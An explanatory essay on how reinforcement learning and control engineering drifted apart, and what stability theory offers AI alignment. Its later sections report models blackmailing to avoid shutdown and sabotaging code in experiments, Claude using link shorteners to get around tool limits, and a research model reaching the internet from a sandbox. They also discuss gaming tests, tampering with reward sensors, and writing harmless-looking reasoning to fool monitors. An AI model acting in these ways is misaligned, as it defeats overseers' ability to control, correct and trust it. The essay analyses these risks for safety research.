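Reinforcement learning researchers and control engineers now often work on the same machines. Whether the first group forgot what the second had learned about instability varies by result, partly because the first group never took up some of the results.

### A reunion and a second separation

Machine learning and control had already separated once before neurocontrol became popular. At a panel in August 1988, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, recalled that artificial intelligence and control had not been clearly distinct in the 1950s and early 1960s. He said that control engineers later chose rigorous results, while AI researchers chose to explore the most powerful systems they could imagine. In *Machine Learning in a Dynamic World*, the panel's organizer, Kokar (1988), described the outcome as "different conferences,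 different journals, different researchers" and warned that the two groups might discover the same things twice. Antsaklis complained at the same panel that many new papers on learning control ignored even the control literature of the 1960s.

The groups then moved closer together for a few years. Sutton, Barto and Williams presented reinforcement learning to control engineers at the 1991 American Control Conference in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*. "Direct" means the learner adjusts the controller without first building a model of the plant. "Optimal" means it minimizes a total cost instead of following a reference trajectory. For example, an engineer who can't specify in advance how each limb of a walking robot should move can still define a cost that is low when the robot moves forward without falling.

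The paper also suggests why the groups separated again. It describes stability as the key issue in tracking a reference and constrained optimization as the key issue in optimal control, and it groups reinforcement learning with optimal control. A reinforcement learning researcher who accepted that division could think the stability theorems of the 1980s addressed a different problem from their own.

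In 2002 Werbos wrote in *Neural networks for control* that the groups working on adaptive critics, who had met at the early neurocontrol workshop, had "drifted apart to some degree". The gap between reinforcement learning and control was larger. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht (2018) called the two communities "practically disjoint", but they never lost contact completely. Andrew Barto had a paper in Yale's workshop on adaptive and learning systems in 1990 and, according to his list of publications, another in 2013. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015), a well-known early paper on the subject, cites work from the 2005 American Control Conference.

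Vernade and colleagues attribute the separation to differences in how the two fields worked. Reinforcement learning developed in simulators, where a learner can crash millions of times, and its researchers judged methods by their scores on standard tasks. Control engineers worked on physical plants and expected a proof. Funding doesn't seem to explain the separation, since the US Office of Naval Research was paying for work that combined machine learning with control in 1988, and the National Science Foundation, where Werbos ran a program, was still asking for joint proposals in 2002.

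The groups also used different words for similar things. Vernade and colleagues match up several of the terms below, and Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues (2019), in *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning*, supply the last three pairs:

| Control engineering | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| Plant | Environment |
| Controller | Policy |
| Cost, to be minimized | Reward, to be maximized |
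| Direct and indirect adaptive control | Model-free and model-based reinforcement learning |
| Persistent excitation | Exploration |
| Leakage | L2 regularization, or weight decay |
| Dead zone | Early stopping |
| Projection | Projected gradient descent |

The translations are approximate. A dead zone only pauses learning, whereas early stopping ends it permanently, usually when the error on a separate set of examples begins to rise.

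### Parameter drift and leakage

Control engineers still teach the problem of drift and its remedies, and some learning researchers know them too. *Predicting non-linear dynamics by stable local learning* (2017), a paper on networks of brain-like spiking units, explains that approximation error can make the weights drift and cites two remedies from the robust adaptive control literature, leakage and dead zones. It uses neither, because the error kept falling in long simulations. That is weak reassurance, since the drifting scalar controller's error also kept falling until the loop went unstable. But drift is less dangerous here because the network predicts a system's motion rather than controlling it.

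Weight decay uses the same formula as leakage, but machine learning researchers didn't have to rediscover it. Statisticians had penalized large parameters in the same way in ridge regression since 1970, to keep a model from fitting the noise in its data (overfitting). Control engineers later used leakage for a different purpose, to stop drift.

Learning researchers have since found other uses for weight decay. *Supervised Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2020) uses it to make a learner forget old examples when the task is changing. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, conclude that it is never useful in modern deep networks as an explicit guard against overfitting. They find that in large language models it lowers the training loss and makes training more stable. The control engineers also used weight decay for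 stability, but they meant the stability of a plant in a feedback loop, not of the training process.

The difference matters because decay pulls the weights toward zero, which is not always a safe value. In the bursting example, leakage reduced the gain until the controller could no longer stabilize an unstable plant. *Machine Learning and System Identification for Estimation in Physical Systems* (2019) discusses a related problem in learned models. Suppose a quantity shrinks by 1% at each step, so that x(k+1) = 0.99x(k), and decay reduces the learned coefficient by a tenth. A model that learns the factor 0.99 ends up with 0.891, and its predictions halve in 6 steps instead of 69. A model that learns only the change, −0.01x(k), ends up with −0.009x(k), and its predictions halve in 77 steps, close to the correct 69. The same work calls weight decay "a blunt weapon" that is poorly suited to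 making learned dynamics stable.

All 17 references checked from *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026) concern deep learning. This is a small sample, but it fits the general pattern. Control engineering and deep learning both kept the formula, but mostly control engineers kept the explanation involving feedback, and even they may be losing it. In *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026) write that the F-15's engineers made the weights decay "to avoid over-fitting", when the engineers' actual problem was that the weights kept growing in flight.

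### Persistent excitation

Reinforcement learning researchers independently arrived at a condition similar to persistent excitation. Sutton and colleagues explain that Q-learning finds the optimal controller if the learner keeps trying every action in every state. With 100 states and 10 actions, it must repeatedly try 1,000 combinations. Persistent excitation can require much less because the engineer has assumed a form for the plant; for example, a single sine wave is enough for two unknown parameters.

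Vernade and colleagues describe the usual method of exploration, taking a random action now and then, as a form of persistent excitation. Learning theory also still uses the original term. *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (Matni, Proutiere and colleagues, 2019) cites a proof that uses persistent excitation, by that name, to show that a model-free learner finds the best controller for a linear plant.

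The duplicated work that Kokar feared did occur in a related area, the study of how learners explore. A learner can explore efficiently by treating each uncertain option as if it were as good as the data allow, which makes it try the options it knows least about. Vernade and colleagues report that control researchers and statisticians discovered this principle independently. The papers they cite date from 1982 and 1985, so the duplication happened before neurocontrol began.

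### Instability from unmodelled dynamics

Neurocontrol researchers have kept this result. Emami and colleagues warn that learning too fast can saturate the actuators and excite unmodelled dynamics, much as Rohrs found. Some machine learning teachers also pass on the general lesson. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, recommends Stein's lecture to readers who want to understand the limits of optimal control.

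The result may never have reached mainstream reinforcement learning, so it may be wrong to say that most researchers there forgot it. The 38 references checked in Sutton and colleagues' paper include works by Werbos and Narendra but nothing on the instability of adaptive controllers, although Rohrs's journal article had appeared six years earlier.

A missing citation can also wrongly suggest that a problem was forgotten. The tutorial by Vernade and colleagues covers the problem that Rohrs's article made famous, but does not cite the article. Its sources are listed alphabetically, and the first 90, which run as far as Sutton, include nothing by Rohrs. They do include a 1986 book on the stability of adaptive systems and a standard textbook on robust adaptive control.

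Gaudio and colleagues suggest that generalization is the closest idea in machine learning to robustness. A model generalizes if it does well on examples it was not trained on, just as a robust controller works despite behavior its designer left out of the model. But test photographs stay the same while an image classifier learns, whereas in a feedback loop the learned gain determines how much the unmodelled behavior matters, as in the example with two actuator lags.

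### Stability while the weights change

Control engineers still derive learning rules from stability proofs, and some have borrowed techniques from deep learning. *Lyapunov-Based Dropout Deep Neural Network (Lb-DDNN) Controller* (2023), for example, combines such a rule with dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during learning.

Reinforcement learning researchers knew from the start that they lacked comparable results. Sutton and colleagues said in 1991 that nobody knew whether the convergence proof for Q-learning would still hold if a network replaced the table of values. At a 1992 neural network conference, Bradtke noted that the few convergence results covered only systems that have finitely many states and change in discrete steps.

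The updates of the most widely used reinforcement learning methods can still diverge. According to Vernade and colleagues, sounder alternatives exist, but few people use them. Even a proof that the critic converges would not show that the plant stays stable while the controller learns. Reinforcement learning researchers knew about this problem but set it aside, which was reasonable while the plant was a simulation.

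### Sontag's second layer

The best candidate for a forgotten result is Sontag's proof that some plants need a network with two hidden layers. It is missing from the first 90 references in the tutorial by Vernade and colleagues, and from Annaswamy and Fradkov's eight examples of work on neural network control. Annaswamy's *Lessons from Adaptive Control* (2023) introduces neural networks with the approximation theorem for one hidden layer, which led to the intuition that Sontag criticized.

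These few lists suggest that control engineers neglected the result as much as anyone, though they can't show that everybody forgot it. The neglect probably made little practical difference, because designers of deep networks use many layers for other reasons and so satisfy Sontag's condition whether or not they know about it.

### Attempts to reconnect the fields

Besides translating terms, Gaudio and colleagues compared Lyapunov functions with regret, the standard measure of performance in online learning. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice. The stability proof for the scalar adaptive controller shows that the total squared error over all time stays below a fixed limit. Gaudio and colleagues argue that this kind of bound amounts to constant regret, whereas online learning researchers are usually satisfied if regret grows more slowly than time.

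The comparison is a little unfair, because the scalar proof assumes no noise. Matni and colleagues report that, for one standard problem with noise, regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of time, and that a simple self-tuning regulator achieves this rate on a plant with one state variable. So a design much like the one that ran the ore crusher in 1973 does about as well as possible by a standard that machine learning researchers now use.

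Matni and colleagues wrote their tutorial to show control engineers how to prove what a controller achieves with a limited amount of data. Before the 2000s, most of the theory described only how a controller would eventually behave. A proof that regret grows no faster than the square root of time is more informative, because it means a hundred times as much data reduces the bound on average regret tenfold.

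Annaswamy's lecture applies old results to new problems. One method learns a plant's parameters using inputs at frequencies chosen to keep the unmodelled dynamics small. The dispute between Rohrs and Åström ended with a similar conclusion. In a simulation, the method outperformed the algorithm it was compared with when there were unmodelled dynamics, and did about equally well when there were none. The lecture also presents a faster alternative to gradient descent, based on a learning rule that Morse devised for adaptive control in 1993, and uses it to sharpen blurred images.

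The abstract of Krstic's 2021 Caltech seminar, *Control has met learning*, describes adaptive control as leaving "a checklist of properties demonstrated or deemed hopeless". The controllers of 1980, for example, were shown to bring the error to zero without learning the true parameters. Guaranteeing that a controller will learn those parameters without persistent excitation is among the properties deemed hopeless.

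A list of properties considered hopeless needs occasional revision, though. The 1980 theorems required the engineer to know which way the plant responds to a push. Emami and colleagues note that designers without this knowledge can use Nussbaum functions, which make the controller try both directions with increasing strength. This removes the assumption, but a controller that starts by pushing hard in the wrong direction may be unsuitable for an aircraft.

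### How much was lost?

The separation arguably did very little harm. The theorems of 1980 covered linear plants, and most of the neural network proofs of the 1990s covered small systems whose full state the controller could measure. Deep learning succeeded on much larger problems without these proofs. Recht, who wants the two fields to work together, writes that no control engineer could fail to be impressed by reinforcement learning's achievements in Go.

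Reinforcement learning has also succeeded outside games. In 2019 Matni and colleagues could still say that it had worked only in simulations or carefully controlled laboratories, but Vernade and colleagues cite later work in which it steered balloons in the stratosphere (2020) and controlled the magnets that confine plasma in a fusion reactor (2022).

This argument is convincing for controllers that learn in a simulator, where retrying after a failure may well take less effort than proving a theorem. Vernade and colleagues cite the balloon and fusion projects as cases where a simulator was available, so those projects provide little evidence about learning that continues on the real plant.

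People who use a successful method may still have something to gain from the older work. Recht tested popular model-free methods on linear plants with quadratic costs, one of the best-understood problems in control. These methods did considerably worse than simply fitting a model and designing a controller for it, and similar differences appeared on some harder, nonlinear problems.

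## What carries over to AI alignment

Recht's comparison used plants whose equations fit on one line, which is partly why the older methods did so well. Nobody can write such an equation for a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text. The model becomes an agent when software runs the commands it writes and adds the results to its input. This makes a closed loop in which the model is the controller and the plant is whatever its commands can affect, including files, websites and people.

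### The case for formal guarantees

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that control theory should be central to alignment research. Perrier complains that most alignment findings are observations of particular models, so nobody knows how far they generalize, and that researchers rarely study how one safeguard affects another. Perrier proposes dividing an AI system into ten layers, from hardware to regulation, and specifying what each layer measures, what it can change and how large an error it passes to the layer above. Process plants already work somewhat like this, with predictive controllers that rely on the PID controllers underneath them.

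Perrier's worked example treats a language model's safeguards as two linked feedback loops. During training, the model's weights w change at each step by an update u plus some noise:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise.

A single score, such as the toxicity of the model's output, depends on the weights through a known list of numbers c:

y(t) = c·w(t) + noise.

An LQG controller, a type that process plant operators chose not to use, determines the updates. When the model is in use, a separate safety layer slightly adjusts the output to keep the score near its target.

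*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components for guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world. A world model predicts the effects of the system's outputs, a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or gives an upper limit on the probability that it won't. A stability theorem has nearly the same form, with the plant's equation as the world model and a region around the equilibrium as the specification. Nobody has to understand the network itself, because the verifier can check the network's outputs.

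They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its precautions within a day. Even a good test record may stop being valid because the world reacts to the system. A self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely may face more aggressive human drivers once they are used to it. Dalrymple and colleagues also point to bridges: about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. (The comparison doesn't separate the effect of theory from that of better materials and inspection.)

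### The case against, and the replies

Critics object that language models have billions of parameters, while the largest neural controllers with full stability proofs have eight state variables in the loop. The effort of checking a region piece by piece grows exponentially with the number of variables, so faster computers won't close that gap. Models also behave in ways nobody predicted from their design, which makes it hard to know what a mathematical description should include.

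Writing the specification may be harder still. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice to stop taking a medicine is harmful depends on the person, the medicine and what the person does next, and people disagree about some cases even when they know all the facts. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. A system that optimizes for an approximate definition of harm may exploit the difference between that definition and what the developer meant.

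The world model also has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that an accurate model of human behavior would itself be a general AI system, which someone would then have to make safe.

Engineers often manage without stability proofs. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company as learning from "iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". The history of control gives this view some support. Factories bought thousands of predictive controllers whose makers couldn't prove them stable, while adaptive controllers with proofs went unstable in Rohrs's simulations.

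Perrier answers the complexity objection by arguing that robust and stochastic control exist to handle systems that nobody can describe completely. This is true, but robust control requires a limit on how much the mathematical model of the system leaves out, and nobody has such a limit for a language model. Perrier goes too far in suggesting that these methods ensure good performance under unforeseen inputs, because they cover only inputs within an anticipated range.

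Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies. One is that a guarantee can include doubts about the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe according to the model, then the system is safe for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this gives 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 0.00001. The calculation is pessimistic, since many modeling errors would do no harm, but it shows how quickly a guarantee weakens as a task gets longer.

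They also suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviors instead of predicting what each person will do. If a manager might approve or reject a payment, the verifier checks that the system is safe either way. Choosing the set is difficult, because if it contains everything a person could conceivably do with a chatbot's answer, almost no answer will pass.

Their most interesting argument is that an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably only if the world is predictable enough to model. So if the world is simple enough for dangerous AI, we can also model it accurately enough to verify safety. Adaptive control gives a reason to doubt this. The scalar adaptive controller succeeds without learning the value of *a*, because it keeps measuring the result and correcting. An AI agent could likewise reach its goal by noticing what went wrong and trying again, with a model far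 too poor for anybody to verify the agent's safety in advance.

Finally, they say that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. They are right, but a test on the real system has an advantage over a proof because it includes whatever the engineers forgot. The F-15's flight tests exposed the rising gain even though nobody had put it in a specification.

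### What a stability proof needs

A stability proof requires a state that somebody can measure or estimate, a target or safe region defined in terms of that state, a model of the plant with a known limit on its error, and a limit on the disturbances. A language model working as an agent meets some of these requirements better than others.

The controller's state is easy to measure. The next piece of text a model produces depends on its weights, the text so far and some random sampling, and the developer can record all three exactly, whereas aircraft sensors always have some error. Working out what these billions of numbers mean for safety is the difficult part. If somebody could calculate from them how close a model was to deceiving its user, that quantity could serve as x.

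Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, have been trying to find such quantities. Google DeepMind's team has shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on narrower practical problems, as Nanda, Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Reading what a model writes is easier, but Lindsey warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that it may catch less as models do more thinking without writing it down. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its reasoning.

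Perrier's example shows what can go wrong when a single score is used in place of the state. Suppose there are two weights and the score is y = w₁ + w₂. The weights (1, 1) and (1000, −998) then both score 2. The controller can hold the sum near its target, but the score gives no information about the difference between the weights, and noise makes that difference wander without limit, which is the same parameter drift seen in the 1980s. Perrier's formulas require the uncertainty about the weights to settle at a steady level, but with two weights and independent noise it doesn't.

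An agent can't observe most of the state outside the model. It can check whether a file exists, but it usually can't find out what somebody did after reading an email it sent.

Developers can often define a safe region for an agent with a narrow job. They can require that a program never read outside its own memory, or that a model in training never connect to the internet, and software can check both. Dalrymple and colleagues give examples from other fields, such as a limit on how dangerous a molecule may be in automated medical research. They rank possible specifications by how much safety each would provide if it worked, from none to a complete account of everything people might want in every situation. A general assistant would need a specification at the top of that scale, and nobody is close to producing one.

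They also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it then has no further pressure to optimize. A control engineer might recognize this as a dead zone.

A more basic problem than the plant model's complexity is that its error can be estimated only from data collected under earlier controllers. Anderson warned in 2005 that a model identified under one controller may be valid only for similar controllers. An agent that is much more capable than its predecessors, or just more persistent, will put websites and people into situations that the old data don't include. The value of ε that held for the old agent may then be far too small.

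That leaves disturbances, which for an agent are the text it receives from users, websites and tools. This text is trivially bounded, because a model can read only a limited amount at once. But a bound helps a stability proof only if small disturbances have small effects. That is roughly true of gusts hitting an aircraft, but not of text, where adding the word "not" to an instruction reverses it. Checking every input is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-word inputs.

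A proof that holds for every disturbance up to size D still holds within that limit even if users choose their inputs to make the model misbehave. However, we don't have a useful way to measure the size of those disturbances.

An open-ended agent therefore meets none of the four conditions well enough for anyone to prove that its effects on the world are stable. A narrower component, such as a network that controls a motor or the software that restricts an agent's access to files, may meet every condition that its own proof requires.

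### A stable loop with the wrong target

An agent could be proven stable and still be misaligned. The cruise control with the faulty speedometer was stable, but it held the car at a speed the driver hadn't chosen.

Perrier's paper contains an accidental example. Its stated aim is to keep the weights near desired values w* by penalizing their distance from w*. But in the printed rule, the update is proportional to w, not to w − w*. With one weight and equal penalties for error and effort, each update removes about 62% of the weight. Even if w* is 2, the weight goes to zero, apart from the noise. Replacing w with w − w* corrects the rule. Both versions are equally stable and converge equally fast, so an engineer who checked only for stability would find nothing wrong with the printed one.

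The measurement itself may also be within the controller's reach. Let r be the desired output, y the actual output and b a false amount that the controller can add to its sensor's reading. The measured error is

e = r − y − b.

The controller can make e zero by moving the plant until y = r, or by leaving the plant alone and setting b = r − y. Either way, the Lyapunov function V = e² falls to zero and the proof is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the corresponding danger for AI, which is that a system trained to maximize a reward based on human feedback might take control of whatever produces the reward instead of doing what people want. A thermostat can't do this because it has no way to reach its own sensor, but an agent that can run commands on a computer might be able to.

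Werbos's suggestion of putting safety into the utility function doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to write the function and protect the measurements it uses. Stability still matters, because an unstable controller will miss even the right target. But alignment is mostly about which target the system pursues, and control theory takes the target as given.

### Assumptions that nobody checked

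Rohrs's simulations suggest that a proof's guarantee can fail in practice because nobody has checked its assumptions, even when they are clearly stated. The 1980 theorems included explicit limits on the plant's order and relative degree, which any engineer could have compared with a real actuator.

The lesson has become more practical because AI has made proofs much less work to produce. Proofs of this kind used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, working with tools from the startup Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that language models suit this task because a small, trusted program checks each proof and rejects any that is invalid, so the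 models' mistakes do no harm.

The checker guarantees that the proof is correct, but not that the theorem covers what matters. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs that call the libraries exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, on every input under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Testing could show far less, since nobody could try every input of that size. But a library that never crashes can still return the wrong answer, and another program might call it in a way that the test programs don't.

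The analogy with control holds less well for software, which leaves much less room for unmodelled dynamics than an aircraft or an agent's dealings with people. The equation dx/dt = ax + u only describes an aircraft, and the aircraft always does something the equation leaves out. A program is already a precise mathematical object, and proofs about compiled code concern the instructions that the processor will execute. These proofs mainly leave out the processor and the operating system, which engineers built to a specification.

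Researchers have tested this lesson directly on neural controllers and confirmed it by finding mistakes in published certificates. Applying it to language model agents is still only an analogy, because nobody has proved a theorem about these agents' effects on the world that could then fail.

### Margins that the score leaves out

On the F-15, the network kept raising the gain to reduce tracking error, which used up a stability margin that the learning rule didn't measure. Other learners may also erode margins they aren't scored on, but this example doesn't show that they always will.

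A learner will tend to use up an unmeasured margin if doing so improves its score, but a margin that rises with the score will improve even though it isn't measured. For example, the learning rule didn't measure the margin against too little gain, and the higher gain improved it.

The same kind of conflict arises for language models whenever a score omits something its designers care about. For example, a model scored on whether its program passes a set of tests can raise its score by writing a correct program or by writing one that recognizes the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues cite several experiments in which AI systems exploited the gap between what people specified and what they intended, as well as theoretical work on why this happens. Experiments have therefore tested this general version of the lesson on AI systems.

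The narrower claim about safety margins is less certain. The ability to follow a model's reasoning is arguably such a margin, and Lindsey reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less informative for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This fits the F-15 pattern, but it doesn't show that training for higher scores caused the decline by the same mechanism, because a more capable model may need to write less down.

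The remedy doesn't carry over easily to language models either. Bosworth could calculate the F-15's stability margin from flight data and suggested feeding it back into the learning rule. The network could improve that margin only by changing how the aircraft responded. But if a developer rewards a language model for reasoning that looks harmless to a monitor, the model can improve its score either by reasoning harmlessly or by writing harmless-looking text while reasoning differently, so the score is no longer a reliable measure of how the model reasons.

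### Good behavior on familiar inputs

A controller that has only received a constant command can track it perfectly with the wrong parameters, and the mistake shows up when the command changes. This is the lesson from adaptive control with the best evidence from present AI systems.

*Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, reviews attempts to stop Claude from misbehaving when working as an agent. After releasing Claude 4, Anthropic knew that its safety training needed to improve, but not which changes would help outside the situations it had already identified. In experiments on older Claude models, the researchers trained directly on cases resembling one of their tests. Scores on that test improved, but results on separate audits did not. A controller tuned on a single command would likewise improve on that command but not on others.

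Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found in an experiment that models would blackmail a user to avoid a shutdown. A year later, their *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026) described four more kinds of misbehavior by leading models in new situations, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

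But Kutasov and colleagues also found an effect that adaptive control doesn't predict. When they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though the model had to act in the test and had only given advice in the training examples. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. Anthropic's summary of *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) describes a related result, in which teaching models what their specification says improved how they generalized from later alignment training.

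In the linear controllers of 1980, a command provides no information about a combination of parameters it doesn't excite. Language models, however, can apparently apply what they learn from one activity to another that looks quite different. For alignment, what a model learns from its training cases may therefore matter more than how closely those cases resemble the test. Persistent excitation offers little help in determining what a model will learn. An engineer can work out which inputs will reveal a linear plant's parameters, but nobody can say what set of training examples would be enough to make a model honest.

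The analogy also fails in a more worrying way, because a plant doesn't change its behavior when an engineer tests it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a capable AI system might recognize a test from features that occur only in testing, and behave differently once testing ends. Varying the tests more would then help less than it does for a controller, since what matters is how the system behaves on inputs it takes to be real.

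### Frozen weights, limited authority and simple monitors

Industry and regulators most readily accepted neural networks that had finished learning before they entered service. These networks could usually adjust the plant only within set limits, and a simpler system could take over if they failed. AI companies now use versions of all three measures, although they could have developed them without control engineering.

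Freezing a language model's weights does less to fix its behavior than freezing a simple controller's, because the model still responds to everything that has happened so far in its task. In the scalar adaptive controller, the two rules u = −kx and dk/dt = gx² never change, and only the stored number k does. A frozen network with memory can implement both rules and hold k in its memory, so it still adapts even though its weights are fixed. Similarly, an agent that keeps notes on what worked can behave quite differently at the end of a long task than it did at the start. A regulator who approves a frozen version of such an agent is therefore approving a rule for changing its behavior.

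Limits on authority work well against a faulty network that pushes a control surface too far. The F-15 limiter's designers could assume that the network wouldn't look for another route to the surface, but AI agents sometimes do look for ways around a limit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, or worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, but they show that a limit on an agent has to cover routes its designers didn't think of. A proof that the tool enforced its written limits could have been correct and still not covered the link shorteners.

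OpenAI's recent practice follows the engineering pattern fairly closely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release. Research models run in sandboxes, computing environments closed off from the outside. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the system also stops a training job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

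OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping research models' output. The system connects all the computing jobs in which the models produce output, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system itself fails, the output also stops.

The delay matters for the same reason as in the Simplex architecture, where a monitor has to act before the plant reaches a state it can't recover from. The 35 seconds begin when someone or something decides to intervene, so they don't include the time needed to notice the problem. If an agent issues a command every two seconds, it can issue about 17 more before it stops, and a thousand agents can issue about 17,000. These commands may do little damage in a closed sandbox, but they could be far too many if the agents have access to a bank's payment system, and stopping a model doesn't reverse what it has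 already done.

AI developers can stop a learned system more easily than the F-15's engineers could. An aircraft needs another controller to take over, whereas a training run can stop at almost any moment and lose only time. This advantage shrinks as people come to depend on AI agents. A hospital or power company that had handed its scheduling to an agent would need something else ready to take over if the agent were stopped.

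The monitor is also more complicated than the one in Simplex, which compares measured quantities such as position and speed with known limits. A check of that kind can detect an internet connection, but deciding whether an agent's plan is deceptive takes a more complicated monitor, which may have failures of its own. Combining several safeguards also helps less if they fail for the same reason. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that two components that each fail one time in a hundred will fail together only one time in 10,000 if their failures are independent. If the same misleading text causes both to fail, they may fail together one time in a hundred, in which case the second component adds no protection.

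Easier formal verification could help most with the systems around the model. A developer who can't prove anything useful about the model may still be able to prove that the sandbox has no memory errors, or that the halting system stops output whenever it loses contact with its controllers. Simplex similarly relies on proofs about its simple parts.

Engineers call a complete argument of this kind a safety case, a structured set of claims about risk with evidence for each. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI says that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behavior. Aircraft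 makers have less of this problem because they can usually assume that the same physics will apply to each new design.

Real use of AI systems has tested parts of this lesson. Sandboxes have leaked, agents have found ways around limits, and OpenAI has stated how fast it can halt a job. The claim that frozen weights, limited authority and monitors will protect people from a capable agent trying to get past them still rests only on analogy, because the aircraft and chemical plants that relied on these measures contained nothing that was trying to defeat them.
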